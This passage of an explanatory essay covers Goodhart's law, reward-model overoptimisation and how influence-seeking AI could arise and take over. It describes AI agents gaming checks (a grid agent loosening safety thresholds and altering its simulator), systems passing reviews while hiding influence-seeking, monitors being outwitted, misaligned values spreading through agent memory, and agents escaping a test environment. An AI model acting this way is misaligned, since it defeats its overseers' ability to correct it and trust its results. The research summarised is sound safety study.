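A law requiring everyone to run a filter would work better, if the heron-lovers passed it while they still had enough influence. It would also remove the indifferent farmers' advantage, but it would make them worse off and so give them reason to resist. In such cases, Carlsmith argues, protecting a value may require some people to constrain others, which is much more dangerous to attempt than an agreement that everyone wants. The extreme case is a competitor with locust-like values, who treats growth as an end in itself and so can't be won over by an agreement that offers less of it.

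Alexander's list contains both problems. Most of the parents with second jobs would welcome an agreement to stop bidding against each other. Cancer is also on the list, and nobody can make an agreement with a tumour. Farming looks more like the second problem than the first, at least in Europe, where farmers grew more numerous as foragers lost their land. The foragers would have liked to stop this, but it isn't clear that the farmers would have. A contest can also involve both problems, as when two rival countries want fewer weapons but one of them also wants the other's territory.

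### Stopping a race that everyone wants to end

Even when everyone would gain from an agreement, each party may hope to cheat while the others keep it. If 999 farmers sign a pact to run filters, the last one earns $999 a month by staying out, while the rest earn $699. Artir proposes a contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign it, and that a court will then enforce. A farmer who refuses to sign would then earn nothing, instead of the $700 a month that each farmer earns if everyone signs.

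This gives every farmer a veto, which somebody might use to demand money. If the last farmer asks the others for $100 a month each, each of them would still earn $600, so paying would be worth it. Artir points out that this changes only who gets the money, not how much there is. That is true if the farmers reach a deal, but talks could easily fail if dozens of them made the same demand. Some might also refuse out of stubbornness. If each farmer had a 1% chance of refusing, a pact would succeed about 90% of the time with ten farmers, but only about once in 23,000 attempts with a thousand.

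The farmers also need to know who is cheating. If inspectors check a tenth of the farms each month, a fine has to be more than $2,990, over four months' profit, to deter a selfish farmer. If they can check only one farm in a hundred, it has to be more than $29,900, and many farms would go bankrupt before they paid it. A reliable sensor on every waste pipe would reduce the necessary fine to about $300.

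Countries have no court that can reliably enforce their agreements, so they often depend on threats to retaliate. The farmers could try this by promising to disconnect all their filters if anybody cheats. But the threat would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would cost each farmer $699 a month, while a single cheat costs each of them $1. A broken filter might also set off the retaliation by accident. Retaliation is more credible between two large rivals, since each can do the other serious harm and is likely to notice cheating. Nuclear arms control had this advantage. Artir mentions the fall in the world's nuclear stockpile as a sign that arms races can be reversed, and for most of that decline two countries owned nearly all the warheads and could watch each other's missile sites by satellite.

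A small enough group of competitors may not need an agreement. If three companies each owned a third of the lake, one that disconnected a filter would save $300 but lose about $333, because the waste would damage all of its own farms. Self-interest alone would lead each company to keep its filters running. With four equal companies, each company's loss per disconnected filter would be only $250, so they would need an agreement again.

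However, keeping the numbers small can take force. One reader answered Artir with the case of Port Lameron Harbour, a Canadian fishery where local people manage their own fishing grounds. They claim exclusive rights to an area running eleven miles along the coast and more than thirteen miles out to sea, and they defend it against outsiders.

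## How does optimising a measure wear away what it stands for?

People can lose something they value by working hard enough towards a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to measure, even when no rival forces them to give up the thing itself. Goodhart's law holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, warning that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. Most people know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

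### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates each with basketball.

In the regressional variant, the mildest, a high score partly reflects the goal and partly luck or error, so picking the highest scorers selects for both. Height helps in basketball, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good. The extremal variant occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in unusual ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In the adversarial variant, other people learn what the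 measure is and exploit it for their own ends, as aspiring players do when they lie about their height.

When people game a measure to earn a reward, the result can be worse than having no measure at all. In a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant of Goodhart's law hardly seems to be what Goodhart meant, and that the adversarial variant is too broad to be very useful. The first objection has some force, because when random error is the only problem, picking the highest score is usually still the best choice available. Optimising a measure wears away what it stands for only if optimising harder makes things worse, which can happen even when nobody cheats and the measurements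 are perfect.

### A service that measures only speed

Suppose a repair service has ten units of effort. It puts two into speed and two into care, and leaves six idle. Its true value to customers is the square root of speed times care, so this value starts at √(2 × 2), or 2. The manager can measure speed but not care, and she tells the staff to get faster.

| | Speed | Care | Idle | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
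| At the start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Half the idle effort goes into speed | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| All the idle effort goes into speed | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Half the care goes into speed | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All the care goes into speed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measured speed rises at every step. Value also rises until the idle effort runs out, so a manager who checked the records at that point would conclude that speed was an excellent guide to value. The last two units of speed have to be taken from care, which raises measured speed by a quarter but leaves the service worth nothing.

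While the staff have slack in the form of idle effort, they can improve what the manager measures without taking effort away from what she doesn't. In Armstrong's election example, parties kept some policy because voters responded to it, but the repair staff answer to a manager who sees only speed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot an objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the robot maximises it. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.

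If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute the objective leaves out ends up at its floor. If care, for example, were still above its floor, the robot could cut it slightly, use the freed resources for speed and score higher, so the state would not be final.

This alone need not be bad. If the value of the repair service were speed plus care, instead of the square root of their product, it would start at 4 and end at 10, and nobody would miss the care. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition. Let $s$ be a state of the world, let $C(s) \le 0$ mean that resources allow it, and let $U(s)$ be the person's utility. For every level of utility $u$, the set

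$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction has to be either impossible or undesirable, so that no amount of speed can make up for ever-worse care. Then, however low a level of utility someone names, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually take the person below it, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The repair service stops at zero because there can't be less than no care. A service whose careless repairs could kill people would have further to fall.

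Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimises only two of these. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below its starting point, whichever two the designer picks.

The theorem's result depends on attributes competing for resources, which they don't always do in practice. If careful repairs led to fewer complaints, and complaints took up time, staff who cared only about speed would still take some care. Most organisations also stop well short of the highest score they could reach. The theorem describes where relentless optimisation of a fixed and incomplete target ends up, but it doesn't show how far any particular institution has moved towards that point.

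### When choosing the highest score still works

A measure can leave nothing out and still contain errors. Suppose a firm hires people by a test score $U$, which equals their true ability $V$ plus an error $X$. Whether the firm should keep raising the pass mark depends on how often very large errors occur.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the average ability of those who pass, $\mathrm{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t]$, changes as the pass mark $t$ rises without limit. The result depends on whether the errors $X$ are light-tailed, with very rare extreme values, or heavy-tailed, with extreme values that become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If errors are independent of ability $V$ and sufficiently light-tailed, and ability has no upper limit, the average also rises without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed and ability has much lighter tails, the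 average falls back to that of the whole population, so the firm does no better than it would by hiring at random.

The difference comes from what most likely explains an extraordinary score. When huge errors in the score are almost impossible, a candidate who gets one probably has high ability and some good luck. When huge errors are merely uncommon, one of them probably accounts for the whole score, and people with huge errors have, on average, ordinary ability.

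The table below gives a worked example in which ability follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In both columns, the errors have three times the variance of ability. They follow a normal distribution in one column and a heavy-tailed one, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, in the other.

| Test score | Expected ability, normal errors | Expected ability, heavy-tailed errors |
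|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 |

When errors are normally distributed, a higher score always suggests a better candidate, although a score of 20 would almost never occur. But with heavy-tailed errors, the best people to hire are those who score a little above 3, and higher scores than that suggest worse candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this reversal the strong version of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

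The firm in this example only wastes its effort and ends up with average staff, although Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic". By contrast, optimising an incomplete target can leave people far worse off than when they started.

The assumption that errors are independent of ability is also doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. A test might reward confident bluffing, which weak candidates may do more often. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and finds that dependence doesn't change the basic result when both the goal and the error are light-tailed, while heavy-tailed errors can still make further optimisation harmful.

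### What AI developers have measured

AI developers face this problem because nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good. They commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train a chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for quality, so the chatbot can learn to score higher without giving better answers.

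Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known early measurements of how optimising a measure can erode what it stands for. They used one large model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As optimising against a smaller model moved the chatbot away from its original behaviour, the large model's score for it first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. They warned that their chatbots weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so more capable systems might not follow the same curves.

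According to an April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the pattern has stayed remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Newer studies have measured what it depends on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true quality can improve:

$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

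Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and $K$ is how far training may move the chatbot from its original behaviour. $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of $K$ and $\log(pM)$ sets the limit. Once $K$ passes $\log(pM)$, more optimisation brings no benefit and risks making things worse.

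More data raises the limit, but very slowly. If $p$ is 1, a developer limited by having only 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double that limit. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people, and the best achievable quality rose about as slowly as they had predicted.

A more accurate judge is not necessarily a better one to train a model against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with a large reference judge on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers reached a higher peak rating when trained under judges that gave only a verdict. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating from the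 reference judge rose to 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. By then, a writer whose judge had received no special training was rated 542, although that judge was right only 60% of the time on the fixed set, compared with 83% for the trained judge.

These results depend on the reference judge, which learned its preferences from Reddit votes, and a small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

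The damage is easier to see in tasks that have right answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy reward. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points.

Rare, enormous errors probably don't explain most of these declines. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found their scores looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. It seems more likely that reward models leave out part of what makes an answer good, as the repair manager left out care, or that training produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from.

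### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines a society where optimising measures wears away what they stand for. If someone wants Bob to vote for Alice, they can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly check whether the help succeeded. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure easily and soon.

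Christiano points out that it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise the satisfaction people report than to help them live good lives. Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure. Machine learning could make this worse, because it can search through very many strategies to find those that raise the measure.

At first the results might be good. A company with many ideas for better products can raise its profits by making them, just as the repair service could get faster by using its idle effort. But Christiano expects companies would eventually make most of their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would make people feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and legislators would pass laws that only seemed to solve problems. When investors tried to use their profits to change the world,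 their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

People might never all agree that things had gone wrong. For a while they really would be getting richer, and well-informed people would disagree about whether society was in good shape. Human reasoning would gradually lose influence to methods refined by trial and error, until current human values were just one force among many.

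Christiano describes what might happen and doesn't estimate how fast. His argument relies heavily on the claim that AI will improve much faster at pursuing measurable goals than at helping people think about goals that are hard to measure. If AI were about as good at explaining to Bob what Alice would do in office as at persuading him to vote for her, the gap might not widen much.

The experiments on reward models support part of this account by showing that optimising a learned proxy can improve quality at first and then reduce it. But the researchers noticed the decline because they had a better measure to compare the proxy with. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether people are living good lives, so a society could keep optimising a proxy well after the results had started to get worse, without knowing it.

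### When people adopt the measure as their own goal

The repair manager still wants good repairs, so if she talked to enough angry customers, she would realise that judging repairs by speed had misled her. She loses that safeguard if she comes to care about speed for its own sake.

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) tells a story about two friends on a long European holiday. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen suspects that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than music or friendship.

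In value capture, someone starts with rich and subtle values and enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning about what to do. Nguyen's examples include retweets, citation rates, school rankings and grade averages.

Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable to this because crisp measures have a "competitive advantage" over vaguer values, both in private thought and in public argument. An academic can easily show a dean that citations have risen by 10%, but would struggle to show that the department's ideas have become deeper. If people keep choosing the reason that is easier to defend, even when thinking alone, the number can gain influence without anyone arguing that it matters more.

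Nguyen objects that people who are captured take their values "off the rack" instead of working them out for themselves and adjusting them in light of their own experience. Somebody else has usually designed the measure. In the abstract of a colloquium talk at Ohio State University, Nguyen adds that the measure often serves the interests of a large institution, such as its need for bureaucratic management. A number that lets a university compare hundreds of departments will probably ignore what is special about each one.

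Adopting a simple measure is sometimes a good idea. Someone who never exercises might buy a step counter to make themselves care more about walking, and be glad of it ten years later. Nguyen's examples are familiar enough to show that value capture happens, but they don't establish how common it is or how long it lasts, since John and Shelley could still leave their Fitbits at home next time.

Value capture makes other failures harder to correct. Most Goodhart failures take away what people value but leave them able to notice the loss. A manager who has come to value only speed, however, would think a very fast service with no care was better than ever.

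### Can people just revise the measure?

People can change a measure when it stops working. The repair manager, for example, could start measuring care once staff had no idle effort left. Staff would then move effort from speed back into care, and value would rise from 4 to 5, its highest possible level, when speed and care each had five units of effort. She would then have to step in again, because staff who saw only the new target would keep moving effort from speed to care.

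The manager has two months to act before all the care is gone if the staff move one unit of effort a month, but only two days if they move one a day.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising the robot's objective can work in their model. At each update, the person must choose the attributes where a small increase would currently help most for the resources it uses. The robot must not waste resources or interfere with the updates, and it must change the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the objective. If the robot might waste resources, the model doesn't guarantee any gain, and the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the robot off at once.

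In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models in rounds. After each round, they collected new preferences about the model's latest answers and trained a new reward model. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, especially when they kept the data from earlier rounds. But the gains shrank after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four in every design they tested.

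Fixing individual failures may not be enough if a system has very many ways to fail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages happen when protective systems shut equipment down, the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The designers could rule out both tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every other trick in advance.

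Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information. Their basic theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This assumption is clearly too pessimistic, but they argue that a limited ability to generalise wouldn't help much. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent with limited capabilities can use even a crude objective to do better than an uninformed one. They think continually updating the objective might also help, but leave open when this would prevent catastrophe.

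Christiano accepts that revising measures would work "for a while". People would notice problems, improve their measures and ban the worst abuses. But as the world became more complicated, finding a better measure would become too hard for unaided human reasoning. People would have to use trial and error for that too, and the search would need an easily measured target of its own. Eventually, the many systems pursuing the old targets would also resist attempts at reform.

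This answer seems right as long as human judgement falls behind. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, a reliable judge assessed the answers in every round, and revision helped a lot. Christiano describes a world where no one can judge reliably, because people can't tell good outcomes from convincing imitations. AI might help them tell the difference, but Raychev and colleagues' results suggest that building judges with higher test scores won't be enough.

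### When nobody chose the measure

In all these cases, someone picked a measure and then got less of what they wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that evolution also applies selection pressure, but nobody started it with a goal. In open competition, as when farming spread, the criterion is whether a pattern survives and grows.

The effect on care can be the same even if the repair manager sets no targets. Suppose customers can judge only speed, and services grow by attracting customers. Services that strip out care will then crowd out the ones that don't. The manager could easily have replaced a target of her own, but she can't change the standard customers use to choose.

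Many real cases combine deliberate choices with effects nobody chose. Universities chose to count publications, and when careers depend on the count, weaker research methods can spread without anyone choosing them. Profit is partly a chosen measure, since governments set up markets for a purpose and can change the rules when companies profit by doing harm. But no government can change the rules for every country, and Christiano expects that any state that seriously slowed down would quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily.

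## How could influence-seeking patterns take hold inside a system built for something else?

Repair staff who care only about speed are still pursuing the target their manager set. Christiano's second story in *What failure looks like* is about systems that meet a target because doing so gets them something else. He is concerned with influence-seeking, meaning behaviour that works to gain or keep power over what happens later, whatever the final goal. Someone who joins a charity only to start a political career may be an excellent fundraiser for years, and no one could tell them from a sincere colleague by looking only at the money raised. Christiano thinks AI training could produce systems like this fundraiser without anyone intending it.

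### Why good performance proves little

Machine learning searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps refining those that score well. If progress continues, the search will eventually reach policies that understand the world in detail and can adapt their behaviour to a goal. Some of them may seek influence. These would score well too, because good performance leads people to rely on a system more, and that gives it influence.

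So far, this shows only that training wouldn't remove influence-seeking policies, not that it would favour them, since a policy that simply did what its developers wanted would also score well. Which kind training produces depends a lot on how often the search comes across each, and Christiano says he doesn't know.

Christiano worries because many different final goals would give a system reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. He also sees a reason for reassurance, which is that training changes successful policies a little at a time, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if the system later became that sophisticated and still misunderstood the goal slightly, a bit more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a better understanding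 would. Christiano concludes that developers could very plausibly get influence-seeking by default. He thinks it possible, but less likely, that they would get it almost every time even if they tried hard to avoid it.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* gives another reason for doubt. Breeding gave dogs habits that worked in the places where people kept them, not a desire for as many descendants as possible. Trained AI systems may likewise learn behaviour that suits their training tasks without acquiring a general goal such as getting reward. This is less reassuring if the training tasks involve long-term planning and gathering resources, since habits that suit those tasks could look a lot like influence-seeking.

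In the 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano considered what happens when developers catch a system misbehaving and give it a low score. The system might learn to behave well, or to misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice. Either would avoid the low score, and he found it "very unclear" which one training would produce. He called the problem plausible and expected that, if it was real, researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence in advance.

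### Suppression and its limits

If developers give more influence to systems that seem honest and helpful, seeming honest and helpful becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano warns that careless testing can make this problem worse.

In a simple example, developers have 1,000 systems, ten of which seek influence. Each round, they review every system, discard those that fail and replace them with copies of those that pass. Straightforward systems pass only 80% of the time because they sometimes make mistakes and don't hide them. The table shows the expected result after 40 rounds.

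| Influence-seekers that pass each review | Influence-seekers' share after 40 rounds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 72% | 0.015% |

If reviewers reject influence-seeking systems even slightly more often than honest ones, they will almost certainly eliminate the influence-seekers in the end. But the same reviews help influence-seekers take over if they pass slightly more often than honest systems do.

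Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". He argues that they depend on the suppressor having some advantage in understanding over what it is trying to suppress. An influence-seeker that could outthink the immune system could avoid detection, and might even gain control of it. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the checking, and the automated checkers could become influence-seekers for the same reasons as the systems they check. In the 2023 talk, he said he expected AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems even if things went well.

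But the advantage may not have to be general. A teacher can examine a cleverer student by choosing questions the student hasn't seen. Developers control what a system learns about its tests, at least at first, and can run the same test on many copies. This could help people keep an advantage for some time after AI systems surpass them in most other ways.

Biology has a similar problem with selfish genetic elements, which are stretches of DNA that spread by getting copied more often than the rest of the genome, even if they harm the organism. Something similar may have harmed the earliest forms of life. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* discusses the hypercycle, a theoretical model of a loop of molecules in which each helps the next one multiply. Selfish mutants, which multiply with this help but don't help other molecules, can destroy the loop. If the model spreads the molecules out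 in space, the loop can resist these mutants, but it is still vulnerable to mutants that cut some of the other molecules out of it.

The comparison shows how something can live off a cooperative system and eventually wreck it. But a selfish molecule can't plan, so its ways of exploiting the system have to evolve by trial and error over many generations. A sophisticated AI system might work out what to do from its understanding of the world.

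In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry raises a different objection to such comparisons. He argues that a gene has a stake in deception because its future numbers depend on whether the deception works, while a deployed chatbot has no such stake because deceiving a user does nothing to spread it. Boudry concludes that chatbots only appear to deceive. His argument is more convincing about deployment than about training, where an answer that fools the judge affects what the system becomes. It also matters less if a system can pursue influence without anything like a gene's interests.

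### Why it applies to a whole economy

Christiano says the argument needs only a large number of patterns that can reason well about the world, some of which may seek influence, and a trial-and-error process that keeps whatever performs well. It doesn't depend on the details of machine learning. Engineers who keep adjusting an automated company to make it more successful are running such a process. They could end up with a company that seeks influence even if none of its parts does so on its own.

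Christiano thinks that building systems out of parts people understand, instead of training everything together to produce a result, could prevent some influence-seeking from arising. But once it has arisen, a complicated economy offers more opportunities to gain influence than a single computer does.

At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful. They might run profitable services or give sensible policy advice. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People would broadly understand the danger but struggle to judge its size, and reducing it might be expensive. If people were good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them enough to act.

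Eventually, society might depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate, because they could gain more from the aftermath of a collapse. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many others. It could also happen more quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that their automated forces ignore it.

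Christiano accepts that any precise version of the story is very unlikely. In 2023 he said that people would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system had turned against them at that point. The danger therefore depends on how much people hand over to AI and on whether the systems fail at the same time. Influence-seekers with different goals might get in each other's way, as competing greedy firms do.

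### Would AI systems evolve to be selfish?

In Christiano's story, a single search can find a fully formed influence-seeking policy. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to strengthen such traits over many generations of AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection. They will differ because companies, armies and individuals want them for different purposes. New systems will resemble old ones because developers adapt existing models, imitate successful ones and reuse the same data. Some will spread faster than others because more people adopt them.

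Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose a company has two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one so closely tied to daily operations that switching it off would be very disruptive. The company will probably keep the second for longer, although nobody chose it for being hard to remove. Similarly, an agent with weak rules against breaking the law has more options than one with strict rules, so it may make more money for its owner.

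Animals often cooperate, but Hendrycks doubts that the reasons they do so would protect people. Animals return favours, but people may eventually have little to offer AI systems. Animals also help their relatives, and AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to humans. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems might do better without people in it. More intelligent systems might also discover moral truths. That would help only if such truths exist, following them is good for humans, and the systems choose to follow them.

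Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complains that Hendrycks offers verbal arguments where a formal model is needed. The complaint is fair because the outcome depends on the size of opposing effects. If selfishness makes an AI system spread 2% faster but developers' checks make selfish systems spread 5% slower, selfishness will decline. Harris's mathematical theory of AI systems that design their own successors is a step toward such a model.

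### Breeders, buyers and rivals

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, make the main objection to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which ones breed. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks relies on a definition broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Developers still decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, so these systems are domesticated. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

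Hendrycks's argument contains the reply that developers aren't the only ones choosing. Companies and governments will pick whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and a developer whose careful system loses customers may have to copy a less careful one. Boudry and Friederich answer with the example of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators demand it and a serious accident can ruin an airline. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition between suppliers would erode standards.

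These examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety. But plane crashes are easy to notice and kill the airline's own customers. Buyers have much less reason to reject an AI system whose harm is hard to see or falls on other people, just as the farmers didn't care about the herons. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that regulators will find it harder to foresee what could go wrong with AI, because it has so many uses.

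Breeders can select only for what they can observe. Potato breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous varieties because they didn't understand the plants' genes. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that people will increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes it hard to test for rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that people bred dogs this way for thousands of years. But unlike a dog, which can hurt only the people near it, an AI system with a hidden flaw might be running in millions of places at once.

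A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular, because a system would already need to be somewhat selfish to want to hide it. Their objection works against Hendrycks, who needs to explain how selfishness builds up, but it is much weaker against Christiano, who thinks a search over policies might find one that already seeks influence. Boudry and Friederich say they haven't ruled out catastrophes of that kind.

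Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they could reproduce without human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this an "ecosystem" scenario, as opposed to a "breeder" scenario in which humans decide what reproduces. A simple computer world called Tierra shows what can happen. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts how the ecologist Tom Ray filled a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves imperfectly and competed for space and processing time. Shorter programs that copied faster spread first. Then parasites appeared that needed other programs to reproduce, followed by defences against them and parasites that lived off the parasites, none of which Ray had designed.

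Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how close such a world is. They point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, though they accept that evolution didn't produce this ability. They want humans to keep absolute, centralised control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. Boudry thinks today's systems are fully domesticated, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

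### Values that spread from one AI system to another

A value could also spread without anyone copying the system that holds it. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* described how this might happen if AI systems had long-term memory. Suppose an AI system usually behaves well but occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. On one of these occasions, it saves a note urging later sessions to care about this too. Later sessions read the note and add to it, until the occasional objection becomes a lasting goal. Values that favour long-term influence would be especially likely to spread this way, because they give a system a reason to pass them on. Tests before release might miss such a goal, since it would develop only during use.

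Redwood Research called the risk "currently speculative" and knew of no clear examples. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argued that selection among saved notes should be weaker and more benign than selection in training, so if training hadn't produced power-seeking values, use probably wouldn't either. The commenter added that this would be less reassuring if developers worked hard to prevent the problem during training and then ignored it during use.

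Das, Tay and colleagues tested parts of this conjecture in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026). They gave an AI agent a misaligned outlook and a task during which it couldn't act on that outlook. They then gave an ordinary agent an unrelated task and access to the first agent's saved notes. In one version, the first agent's instructions described only what it cared about, without telling it to do anything harmful or to pass anything on. The ordinary agent still carried out a harmful action in 18% of runs. Each of the 11 models tested did so in at least one of 20 scenarios.

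This is good evidence that one agent can pass a goal to another through memory. It is little evidence of how often such goals would arise, because Das and colleagues introduced the misaligned outlook themselves, and they note that current models don't generally pursue goals like these. They also didn't show a rare attitude becoming steadily more common, which is the part of Redwood Research's story that most resembles selection.

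In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that make the agents holding them pass them on. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread, such as a love of whales or the view that AI should dominate humans. To find wording that spread well, they had a language model rewrite that agent's instructions over many generations and kept the most successful versions. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the belief by the end.

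Some agents dropped their coding work and started a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on three of the models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Beliefs also spread poorly when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues judged the threat to be real but limited.

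The wording that survived often had a similar style, whatever belief it expressed. It focused on consciousness, persistence and resonance, and read like science-fiction role-play. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a "viral persona". It is a small but real example of a greedy pattern, because nobody had asked for it and it kept emerging from a process that rewarded only spreading. However, the conditions were unusually favourable, since the experimenters were deliberately selecting for ideas that spread.

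Agents have also shared information outside such experiments. Das and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents taking cybersecurity tests at OpenAI got out of their test environment. Agents in separate test runs left notes that later agents read and built on. They were coordinating to solve their tests, so the incident shows agents sharing knowledge in ways nobody planned, but not a new value spreading. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites other research in which misalignment spread between models through interaction, without further training.

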